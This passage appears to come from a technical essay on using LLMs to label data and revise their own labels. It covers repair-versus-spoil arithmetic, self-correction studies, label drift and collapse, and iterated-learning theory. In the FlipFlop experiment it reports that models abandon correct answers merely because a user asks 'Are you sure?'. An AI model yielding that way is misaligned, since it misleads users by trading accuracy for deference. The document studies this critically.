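The tests covered six datasets of 1,454 to 164,236 items each. Three were fairly easy (fake news, Romanian satire and unsafe chatbot responses), and three were harder (sentiment about COVID-19, patents for green plastics, and how strongly molecules bind to proteins). Accuracy improved over the rounds on most of the six datasets. On the harder tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also revised their own answers using written feedback. Their results improved slightly on sentiment and got worse on the other two tasks, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained nothing from revising.

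The classifier has the advantage of learning from patterns in thousands of items, including patterns the LLM hasn't learned. The method differs from a revision pass because the classifier labels one item at a time, and other items affect it only through training. This approach needs a large dataset and a first pass that is clearly better than guessing. In one fake-news experiment where the LLM's labels were about 60% accurate, the rounds brought little improvement, although accuracy on the protein task improved from about 55%. A single trace with 200 sentences would be far too small, but an analyst with thousands of traces could try the method, for example to separate "checking" from everything else.

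### Dialogue and documents

All the positive results so far concern items with no natural order, and there seems to be no published test on dialogue or documents. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) would suit such a test, since it contains students' conversations with a chatbot in an AI course. An LLM labelled the purpose of each student's turn, and its prompt included the whole conversation up to that turn. It labelled each turn once, without seeing later turns, and the paper describes no revision.

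The dataset also shows why such a test would need careful preparation. On 154 turns set aside for checking, agreement on broad labels was only 0.578 between human annotators and 0.582 between people and the LLM. On more specific labels, agreement was 0.538 and 0.493. When people disagree this much, it is unclear what a more accurate label would be. The sample is also small, so a gain of three percentage points, about the largest GPT-4o achieved, would amount to about five turns.

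## When review turns correct labels into wrong ones

A change in accuracy shows only the net effect of wrong labels corrected and correct labels made wrong. GPT-4o's gain of one to three percentage points might therefore reflect a few corrections, or many corrections and almost as many new errors. The new errors are overcorrection if they arise because the prompt asked for a review.

### The arithmetic of flips

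Let a be the accuracy before a revision pass. If the pass spoils a share f of the right labels and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

Suppose f = 5% and r = 30%. The repair rate is six times the spoil rate, but the pass can still do harm.

| Accuracy of 1,000 labels before | Right before | Spoiled | Repaired | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 45 | 30 | 885 |
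| 70% | 700 | 35 | 90 | 755 |

A pass raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than af, which is the same as

r/f > a/(1 − a)

If the first pass is 70% accurate, review raises accuracy only when the repair rate is more than 2.3 times the spoil rate. The ratio must be more than 9 at 90% accuracy and more than 19 at 95%. A more accurate first pass makes it harder for review to help, because it leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct labels to spoil.

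If both rates stay constant, accuracy approaches A = r/(r + f), which is 85.7% in this example. Each pass multiplies the remaining distance from A by 1 − f − r, or 0.65 here, so the accuracy after t passes is

a(t) = A − (1 − f − r)ᵗ (A − a(0))

The set that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%, 87.5% and 86.9%, while the one that starts at 70% rises to 75.5%, 79.1% and 81.4%. The limit A is also the break-even accuracy, so a set gets worse if it starts above A and better if it starts below. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has a formula of the same form for models that revise their own answers over many rounds.

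The formula for a single pass holds by definition. The long-run limit also assumes that f and r are the same in every pass, and that a label that has survived five reviews is as likely to flip as one that has survived none. In practice, reviews probably fix the easiest errors first, which lowers r, and flip the least certain correct labels early, which lowers f. If stored answers are reused, an item whose prompt hasn't changed can't flip. In a revision pass, a label that review has made wrong is also used as evidence about its neighbours, so f and r depend on the accuracy of the whole set. The limit is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to the final accuracy.

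### Reviews that add no evidence

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. When 95.5% of answers are already correct, review must repair wrong answers at about 21 times the rate it spoils correct ones just to keep accuracy the same. The drop means that review spoiled at least 6.8% of the initially correct answers, and more if it also repaired some wrong ones.

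Also in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment on classification tasks, which are closer to labelling. A model classified an item and then received a challenge, such as "Are you sure?", that gave no reason to think the answer was wrong. The ten models changed nearly half of their answers on average, and all of them became less accurate. These models are long outdated, and a challenge puts more pressure on a model than a neutral revision prompt does. But the experiment shows that models can change correct labels without any new evidence against them.

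Later results depend heavily on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several published methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. The table shows the change in percentage points on six of the datasets for three methods that use no outside tools.

| Dataset | Accuracy without review | RCI | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools |
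|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | +1.4 | +22.1 | +0.7 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2% | +5.9 | +8.2 | −12.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1% | −0.2 | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | −3.7 | +1.1 | −16.1 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 80.8% | −1.1 | +4.7 | −11.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 86.5% | +0.5 | +5.3 | −18.8 |

All three methods have the model criticise or reflect on its own answer before trying again, yet one improved accuracy on every dataset while another reduced it on five of the six. Self-Refine gained most on GPQA, where accuracy started lowest and there were the most wrong answers to fix. That starting accuracy is suspicious, because guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer gained 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine, so some of the benefit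 may come from extra reasoning rather than review.

Models seem less likely to change their answers, right or wrong, when they choose from a fixed list. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions as multiple choice and as free text, and had them review their answers up to five times. The models often changed their free-text answers. The early changes were mostly improvements, but later rounds turned more and more correct answers into wrong ones. In multiple choice, the models nearly always kept their correct answers and rarely corrected wrong ones.

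Even the best models scored only about 50% on the multiple-choice questions about ambiguous pronouns, so there were plenty of errors to correct. If labelling works the same way, an ordinary review with no new evidence would leave first-pass accuracy almost unchanged. However, the models were small or mid-sized and could see all their earlier answers in the conversation, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves.

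It is less clear whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 word problems and asked each to check and correct its own wrong solutions. The last column below applies the break-even condition to Li's results.

| Model | Accuracy before | Errors repaired | 95% interval | Spoil rate that would cancel the repairs |
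|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% | 13.6% |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which are harder for them to repair than arithmetic mistakes. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek's rate rests on only 30 errors, the intervals overlap, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

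According to the last column, DeepSeek would lose accuracy if review spoiled more than 1.1% of its correct solutions. Even if its true repair rate were 35%, the top of the interval, the limit would be only 2.2%. Li didn't ask the models to correct solutions that were already right, so their actual spoil rates are unknown.

### Repair and spoil rates of recent models

Few studies report both rates for labels. One recent example is *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), in which models used images and measurements to sort alerts from a sky survey into five classes, such as asteroid and supernova. For each of five model configurations, the researchers then chose 35 items on which the model had given its own reasoning a low score. The model classified each of these items again with its first answer attached.

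| Model | Spoiled | Repaired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 0 of 18 | 10 of 17 | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 0 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 3 of 16 | 6 of 19 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 3 of 10 | 4 of 25 | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 6 | 0 of 29 | 17.1% | 17.1% |

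"Thinking" means the model wrote out extended reasoning before answering. Claude corrected more than half of its errors without making any correct labels wrong, whereas GPT-5.4's corrections and new errors partly cancelled out. Gemini changed no labels, though it gave its reasoning higher scores the second time.

The samples are very small. A model that spoils 15% of correct labels on average would still leave all 18 intact about one time in twenty. Claude scored 80% after review, well above its best score of 60.6% on the full set of 1,500 alerts, so these items may have been unusual or the second prompt may have helped in some other way. The models were also uncertain about these items, and the same rates may not apply to labels in which a model is confident.

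*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen more recent models on multiple-choice problems about running LLMs efficiently. Each problem asked which of four designs would work best. The model could read the code and predictions of a simulator in which the researchers had planted a flaw. Despite the flaw, the simulator recommended the right design on half of the problems and a wrong one on the other half. After the model chose a design, the researchers asked it in a second request to review the choice and name any flaw that mattered. The table combines both halves for seven of the models, with 174 answers from each model.

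| Model | Spoiled | Repaired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 153 | 14 of 21 | 87.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 137 | 14 of 37 | 78.7% | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 9 of 102 | 23 of 72 | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 of 94 | 20 of 80 | 54.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 89 | 31 of 85 | 51.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 89 | 17 of 85 | 51.1% | 52.3% |
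| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 50.0% | 49.4% |

Current models can improve their own answers. Twelve of the thirteen models ended with more right answers than they started with. The result for GPT-6 Astra is especially encouraging because it started at 88%, where the repair rate must be at least seven times the spoil rate for accuracy to rise, and it easily met that condition.

However, the review also directed the models' attention to the simulator's flaws, and they could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in 4% of its first turns but had read it in 80% of conversations by the end. The review therefore resembles a revision pass that shows the model text it hasn't seen before. Hwang and colleagues ran no control in which the models made a second, independent attempt, so the benefit of reviewing can't be separated from the benefit of more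 reading and computation.

The overall gain from review also depended on the even split between problems where the simulator was right and problems where it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol initially accepted the simulator's output on almost every problem. With review, it lost 10 correct answers on the 87 problems where the simulator was right and gained 31 on the 87 where it was wrong. If the simulator had been right on nine problems in ten, the same rates of loss and gain would have lowered the model's accuracy from 89% to 83%. A revision prompt that works on a difficult test set could therefore lower accuracy on ordinary material, where most of the first labels are right.

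### Why correct labels flip and wrong ones stay

Asking a model to review something can suggest that there is an error to find. In another test, Hwang and colleagues added a sentence to the first request, telling the model to read the simulator's code and check it against a description of the real system. When the simulator was wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 34 to 59 out of 87. When it was right, the score fell from 76 to 60. The researchers note that the sentence may have hinted at a mismatch. It also made the model read code that it had mostly ignored, so the experiment can't show whether the scores changed because the model suspected an error or because it had more information.

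Models can also find fault where there is none. In all 18 of its errors with an unaltered simulator, Grok 4.7 questioned sound measurements and abandoned a correct recommendation. Hwang and colleagues mention that in code review, prompts that ask for explanations and fixes can lead models to reject more correct programs.

Reasoning models sometimes second-guess themselves without being asked to. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) attributes 22–35% of their self-corrections to suspicion without explicit evidence of an error. Many of these self-corrections questioned reasoning that was already right. How often a model revises its answers can also vary greatly by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its answers in the word-association game Codenames, far more than in the other games covered by *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction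 Help?* (2026). A high flip rate alone doesn't show whether the changes made the answers more accurate.

Models also defer to what is already in the conversation. In the FlipFlop experiment, this meant changing an answer when the user doubted it. Deferring to an earlier answer has the opposite effect and leaves errors in place. How strongly a model defers to that answer depends partly on who appears to have written it.

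Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing exactly the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The measure of the difference, which Tsui calls the blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Across 14 open-weight models without special reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. If a model with that blind spot reached the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake was the user's, it would do so only about 28% of the time when the mistake appeared to be its own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which tested nine models, also links whether a model explicitly flags a planted error to the role in which the error appears.

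Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several collections of ordinary training conversations, the typical reply contains no words like "wait" or "hold on" that introduce a correction. In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without retraining. But the measure covers only answers that contain an error, and adding "Wait" after a correct answer might lead the model to replace it with a wrong one.

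A revision pass that starts a new conversation for each item probably avoids much of the blind spot, because the current label is then part of the user's message. The prompt can also attribute the label to "an automatic pass", as the prompt for sentence 50 does. This removes one obstacle to fixing errors, but it may also make the model more likely to change correct labels.

Some errors will remain however the prompt is worded, because the model can't detect them. When Chen and colleagues' models first classified the alerts, every configuration recognised fewer than 8% of the active galactic nuclei, which are bright centres of distant galaxies. The four most accurate configurations labelled more than 90% of these nuclei as variable stars. Asking a model to look again at the same image is unlikely to correct a mistake it makes so consistently.

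In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether individual reasoning steps were sound, a task close to labelling traces. Its accuracy on 1,000 steps rose from 79.0% to 85.7% after correction, essentially because it wrongly rejected fewer sound steps (76, down from 144). The reported figures imply that about 84 of the steps were unsound, and that the model caught 18 of them before correction and 17 after. Calling every step sound would have been about 92% accurate. The method also uses a separate diagnostic set, so this isn't a test of unaided review.

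### Planted errors are easier to repair

Some experiments appear to show much better self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, and the original model continued as if it had written everything itself, without being asked to look for errors.

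On the GSM8K word problems, a planted mistake lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no special reasoning training, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters solved only about 9–12% of the problems after a mistake in their own text, though some occasionally corrected an error unprompted.

These results show that models can repair errors, and strong reasoning models can do so very well. But the results don't establish a repair rate for ordinary labels, because a planted mistake often contradicts something plainly visible in the prompt. In one example, the problem gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, the altered solution uses 1.5, and Llama detects the difference. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors may be unusually easy to detect.

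A model's own errors are different because it checks them with the same knowledge and habits that produced them. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. If 90% of labels are correct and review repairs 10% of the wrong ones, it lowers accuracy when it spoils more than about 1.1% of the correct ones.

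### Asking for more evidence before a change

A revision prompt can discourage changes based on suspicion alone. In a smaller experiment, Hwang and colleagues instructed the reviewing model that if it thought the simulator had a flaw, it had to compare the flaw's effect on each design and look for evidence that would overturn the existing advantage. They also told it not to "drop or keep the recommendation merely because a limitation exists."

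They tried this on two batches of problems. Where the simulator was right, the models got 59 and 60 answers right out of 60, compared with 53 and 55 after the ordinary review. Where it was wrong, they got 38 and 37 right, compared with 36 and 35. The wording therefore helped the models keep correct answers without making them keep more wrong ones. The experiment was small and used separate conversations for each version, so differences in the first answers may explain some of the gap. For labels, a similar instruction could tell the model to change a label only if it can point to words in the text that fit the new label's definition and not the old one's.

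Limiting review to the labels that need it most also helps. The break-even condition applies to any group of labels. Suppose the 1,000 labels from the first example, with 90% accuracy overall, consist of 800 that are 95% accurate and 200 that are 70% accurate. With f = 5% and r = 30% in both groups, reviewing everything leaves 885 correct labels, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Reviewing only the weaker group keeps the 760 correct labels in the stronger group and raises the number in the weaker group from 140 to 151. The total is then 911, which raises accuracy by 1.1 points. The groups could be different labels or types of text, and a sample of gold-labelled items can show which groups are less accurate.

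Another option is to require more than one vote to change a label. If the model reviews each label three times and a change needs two votes for the same new label, a spoil rate of 5% falls to at most 0.7%, while a repair rate of 30% falls only to 21.6%. A set at 90% accuracy would then rise to about 91.5%. This calculation assumes that every correct label has the same independent 5% chance of flipping on each vote, but voting doesn't prevent a mistake that the model makes every time.

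The most thoroughly tested version of this idea is CANE (Cluster-Aware Noise Estimation), the hybrid of an LLM and a neural network from *Where LLM Annotators Fail*. The items are research papers or web pages, and the links are mostly citations or hyperlinks. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the items into clusters with similar features, and have the LLM label some typical items from each.
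2. For every combination of cluster and label, estimate the LLM's reliability R. This is the average share of an item's labelled neighbours, either linked or similar, that have the same label as the item.
3. Train the network on the LLM's labels, and add its most confident predictions to the set. Where R is low, require more confidence.
4. Retrain the network and compare its predictions with the current labels. If they differ, change the label only if the share of labelled neighbours that support the prediction is greater than 0.5 + 0.5R.
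5. Repeat step 4 until no label changes.

Changing a label with an estimated reliability of 0.8 requires support from more than 90% of the labelled neighbours, while just over 60% is enough for a label with a reliability of 0.2. Estimating reliability doesn't require gold labels.

The researchers tested CANE in ten settings, pairing each of five graphs with two types of network. The runs settled after an average of 2.4 to 4.0 rounds, depending on the setting, and the first round made 83–98% of the changes. Of the 4,787 changes they checked against gold labels, 56.8% corrected a wrong label and 23.0% made a correct label wrong. The other 20.2% replaced one wrong label with another, which adds to the number of flips without affecting accuracy. The correction step increased the number of correct labels in nine of the ten settings.

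This is good evidence that cautious revision can help, but the varying thresholds explain only a little of the benefit. Removing the reliability estimate from the method lowered accuracy by just 0.49 percentage points on average. Most of the gain must have come from other parts, such as the network's ability to learn from the whole graph and the requirement for support from neighbours. The results also don't show how well an LLM would perform if it proposed the changes itself.

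The reliability estimate also has a weakness, because it counts shared errors as a sign of reliability. In one cluster of the Cora citation graph, 96% of the papers belonged to the same class, and the LLM labelled none of those papers correctly. Because neighbouring papers had almost all received the same wrong labels, the method rated those labels as reliable and made them harder to correct. A small sample of gold labels would have exposed the problem.

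CANE's threshold doesn't transfer directly to short stretches of text. In the idealised run on sentences 50 to 58, sentence 51 changed to "checking" when only one of its two neighbours had that label, which is 50% support. CANE's rule always requires more than that, so the correction would have stopped at the edge of the passage. The rule would also have blocked the change at sentence 50, because that change was based on the wording of sentence 49, not its label.

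For a trace, it makes more sense to apply the threshold to repeated decisions by the model, which can take both text and labels into account. An analyst might require three of five votes to change a label in a weak group and all five in a strong one. There seems to be no published test of this version.

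## How the whole label set drifts or collapses

When a label changes in a revision pass, the next prompts for neighbouring items change too. A wrong change can therefore cause others, and over several passes errors can spread from sentence to sentence through the whole set. Common labels may replace rare ones, or the labels may settle into a tidy pattern that doesn't match the definitions. Any such movement away from the intended definitions is called drift. Collapse is the extreme case, in which accuracy falls to about chance or nearly all items get the same label.

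### Errors that spread

Suppose the first pass wrongly labels sentence 23, where 6 × 65536 = 393216 first appears, as "checking". The next few sentences are ordinary calculation, and the model is 70% sure of that for each one from its text alone. Each prompt shows only the previous sentence's label, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.8, as in the earlier example of an informative neighbour.

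The model's confidence that sentence 24 is "calculating" then drops to 45%, so its label flips. The new label has the same effect on sentence 25, and the error spreads until it reaches a sentence whose text alone makes the model more than 74% sure of its label.

Showing the model the sentences on both sides gives much better protection. The correct label at sentence 25 cancels the wrong one at sentence 23, so sentence 24 keeps its label. But if sentences 23 and 25 are both wrong, sentence 24 keeps its label only if the model gives that label a probability above 89% based on the text.

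A model's errors are rarely independent. Whatever made it mislabel one sentence will probably affect similar sentences nearby, so wrong labels tend to come in groups. If 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, only 4% of sentences would have two wrong neighbours, but when errors are grouped the share is usually higher. The correct labels between wrong ones are the most likely to flip.

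### Rare labels that disappear

The same arithmetic makes it harder to keep labels that usually occur one at a time. When "Let me compute each term" falls between two calculations, it also keeps the label "planning" only if confidence in that label is above 89%.

In a hypothetical trace of 200 sentences, 40 are planning. Thirty of these stand alone between two calculating sentences, and the model's confidence is below 89% for 15 of those. One pass changes these 15 labels to "calculating". If it also corrects 20 stray errors inside long calculations, accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but more than a third of the planning labels are lost. The revised labels would be worse for an analyst who wanted to study planning. Later passes can't easily restore the lost labels, because fewer sentences now have a "planning" label nearby to make that label more likely.

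Models trained on their own text provide related evidence. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B this way for ten generations. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages written by the current one. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and the relation between frequency and loss closely matched data on human speakers (R² = 0.94). This supports the pattern only by analogy, because the labels are put in a prompt rather than used for training.

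### One label for everything

Rare labels can keep disappearing until only one label is left. Once every sentence in the trace is labelled "calculating", every prompt shows only that label, and a model that follows the neighbouring labels will keep it for every sentence.

Internal coherence maximization has the same weakness, because labels that are all the same are very easy to predict from one another. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules against contradictions, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the better of two responses, but it rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The difference may come from how much the model could tell from the items themselves. Without examples, its accuracy was about 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so the Alpaca texts gave it little reason to label items differently.

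A set can also collapse by chance, with no bias towards either label. Take ten sentences, three labelled "checking" and seven "calculating". Suppose that on each pass the model ignores the texts and labels each sentence at random, with probabilities equal to the labels' shares in the current set. Averaged over many runs, the share of "checking" stays at 30%, but in a single run it varies from pass to pass, and once it reaches 0% or 100% it can't change again. Eventually, 30% of runs end with "checking" everywhere and 70% with "calculating" everywhere. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, derived this result for repeated predictions about coin flips.

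Chance alone takes many passes to collapse a large label set. In a set of n sentences, the expected probability that two randomly drawn labels differ falls by a fraction 1/n in each pass, which is 10% for ten sentences but only 0.5% for 200. If a large set collapses within a few passes, the cause is more likely to be a model that assigns the most common label more often than its share of the set than chance.

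### A coherent pattern with the wrong meaning

Labels can remain varied and still lose their intended meaning. Suppose that over several passes every sentence with an equation becomes "calculating", every remark about the next step becomes "planning", and every sentence with "wait" or "correct" becomes "checking". The labels now follow a sentence's form rather than its function, so the label on sentence 50 is wrong under the definitions in the revision prompt. These labels would probably score better on coherence than the right ones, since a sentence's form is easier to predict than its function.

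Wen and colleagues built a task to show that coherence can't identify a concept the model has no reason to consider. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and the gold label always marked that poem as better. The prompt was only a question about which poem was better. With Llama 70B, internal coherence maximization did no better than random guessing, because poems can be ranked consistently in many ways and nothing in the prompt indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

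A written definition would have made the sun task easy, so the test is weak evidence about runs with a good guidebook. The experiments by Canavan and colleagues are more worrying because their prompts did state the intended concept. They tested plain prompting, bootstrapped prompting and several kinds of probe on base versions of Llama 3.1. Bootstrapped prompting feeds a model's labels back to it as examples, and a probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input.

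In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a misleading cue. The model had to decide which of two solutions to a word problem was more correct, after reading that a professor had given an answer that matched one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the researchers don't name bootstrapped prompting as an exception. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the size of the loss depends on how prominent the cue is to the model.

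Another experiment, with no planted cue, used political statements from a fact-checking site. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method labeled most statements correctly. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method, including bootstrapped prompting, still matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exception was a method that combined many probes.

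The result appears to include plain prompting with no examples. If so, the wrong concept was there from the start, and feeding the labels back failed to remove it. This is not strictly drift, but the outcome is the same for an analyst. Judging political claims is also hard for an 8-billion-parameter model that must answer without reasoning, and a model that can't tell which claims are true can judge them by little except how they sound.

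Bootstrapped prompting did better on comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, it was the only method whose labels matched explicitness clearly better than toxicity. But on political questions with no correct answer, it came to mark all the liberal answers as correct, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Feeding labels back can therefore strengthen the intended concept or a rival one, and these experiments don't show how to predict which.

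Unequal classes also cause problems. In another test, each item was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or malicious, and the methods had to rank the malicious ones as more suspicious. When 99% or 100% of the training items were safe, no method that used those items, including bootstrapped prompting, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on an unrelated set of simple number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70B model, since the imbalance couldn't affect it. The imbalance isn't the only cause of the low scores, because they were already low with equal classes. The researchers partly blame irrelevant features such as answer length.

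Imbalance doesn't always hurt. In a version that used solutions to word problems, two types of probe did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and clearly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues found the first result surprising. The results suggest that the effect of unequal classes depends on the method and on which class is more common, so a skewed trace won't necessarily fail.

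### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Some runs improve before they collapse, so the collapse is hard to detect without gold labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce internal coherence maximization with the original code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote, accuracy reached about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues had reported about 80% on new items for the same task.

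The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched those of the published runs, so the cause is unknown. Other groups reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues. The Alpaca run is unlikely to have collapsed into a single label, because the method included a rule against contradictory labels. An accuracy of 46% is about what choosing randomly between the two responses would give.

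The search adds items gradually, so accuracy may have peaked when only a small part of the set was labeled. If it peaked after 20 items, later labels no better than chance would be enough to explain the fall. If it peaked after 128, the other 128 labels would have to be only about 17% accurate to explain it, so it would be more plausible that correct labels had flipped.

Shrivastava and colleagues decided against reporting the accuracy at the peak, because finding it requires gold labels.

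Training a model repeatedly on its own labels produced a similar collapse. When Shrivastava and colleagues moved from small training sets to the full ones, some methods fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. These methods generated new labels between training steps, so each change to the model affected the labels it learned from next. Generating the labels once at the start and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but on small sets one of the methods did significantly worse with fixed labels. With fixed labels, training on the full sets also brought no improvement over training on the small ones.

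Revision passes can do the equivalent of fixing labels by always showing neighbours' first-pass labels instead of revised ones. The prompts then stay the same from pass to pass, so there is no reason to run more than one revision pass. This prevents errors from building on one another, but it also prevents corrections from spreading inward from the edge of a passage.

In their text-generation study, Guo and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a different measure, how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation and had fallen to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise might have come from cleaning up messy starting text, so they repeated the experiment with perfectly regular text. The measure still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that further rounds are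 safe.

### Why repeated learning moves towards the prior

A theory from the study of language evolution predicts where such chains end. In iterated learning, one learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if every learner follows Bayes' rule with the same prior. The prior is the probability P(h) that a learner gives each hypothesis h before seeing any data. A learner needs a lot of evidence to adopt a hypothesis with a low prior.

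In a revision pass, the data are the labels in the prompts, and a hypothesis is a way of interpreting them, such as "recalculation counts as checking". The next learner is the same model in the next pass.

Suppose each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the data d. If the previous learner's hypothesis followed the prior, the new one has the distribution

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

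where P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. Griffiths and Kalish show that a chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, as long as it can't get trapped. The first labels are only one piece of evidence, whereas the prior has an effect in every round.

Their simplest case has two hypotheses and fits the repeated equation well. Suppose the model has a 60% leaning towards calling recalculation "calculating", but the analyst wants "checking". Each round passes on one labelled sentence. Half the sentences get the same label under either convention, and 5% of labels are random errors. The labels start out following the analyst's convention, and the table gives the probability that the model has switched to the other one.

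| After round | Learner picks in proportion to probability | Learner always picks the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| Long run | 60% | 95% |

A learner that always picks the most probable hypothesis turns a mild leaning into near certainty. Half of the sentences carry no information about the convention, and after each of those the learner picks "calculating". Any leaning between 50% and 95% therefore ends up at 95%. Running an LLM at temperature zero could strengthen a small bias in a similar way. The table exaggerates the speed, since a real prompt contains several labels and passes on more information in each round.

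Zhu and Griffiths (2024) built chains like this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each, and the predictions settled into a stable distribution that resembled results from human participants.

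In another experiment, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths treat this drift as a prior belief, which also appears in human studies. Cui and Yu argue that the drift doesn't require a belief about coins, because a model that repeats the observed proportion will end at one extreme by chance, as in the example with ten sentences.

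If a prior drives the changes, chains that start from different points should all reach the same distribution, but if the model is copying, the outcome depends on the start. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o mini's coin predictions depended on the start, almost exactly as expected from copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and so did all the models on the lifespan task. An analyst could apply this test to labels by revising the same trace from two or three different first passes.

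Other work broadly supports the theory. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs often start from biased priors but update them on examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Guo and colleagues report that *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues) proved that repeated self-training strengthens a model's prior biases if learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), LLMs passed texts along a chain, and biases too small to notice in one step built up over many. This effect was stronger for the texts' toxicity than for their length. None of these experiments revised a set of labels, and most of the models are now old.

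### When the text stays in view

In Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, the items carry no information about which hypothesis is right. A revision prompt is different because it includes the same sentences and label definitions in every pass.

Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, extended the theory to learners who expect a language to suit the things it describes. The items then favour some hypotheses before the learner sees any labels. If each learner's items are a representative sample, the chain approaches

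Σ_x P(h | x) Q(x)

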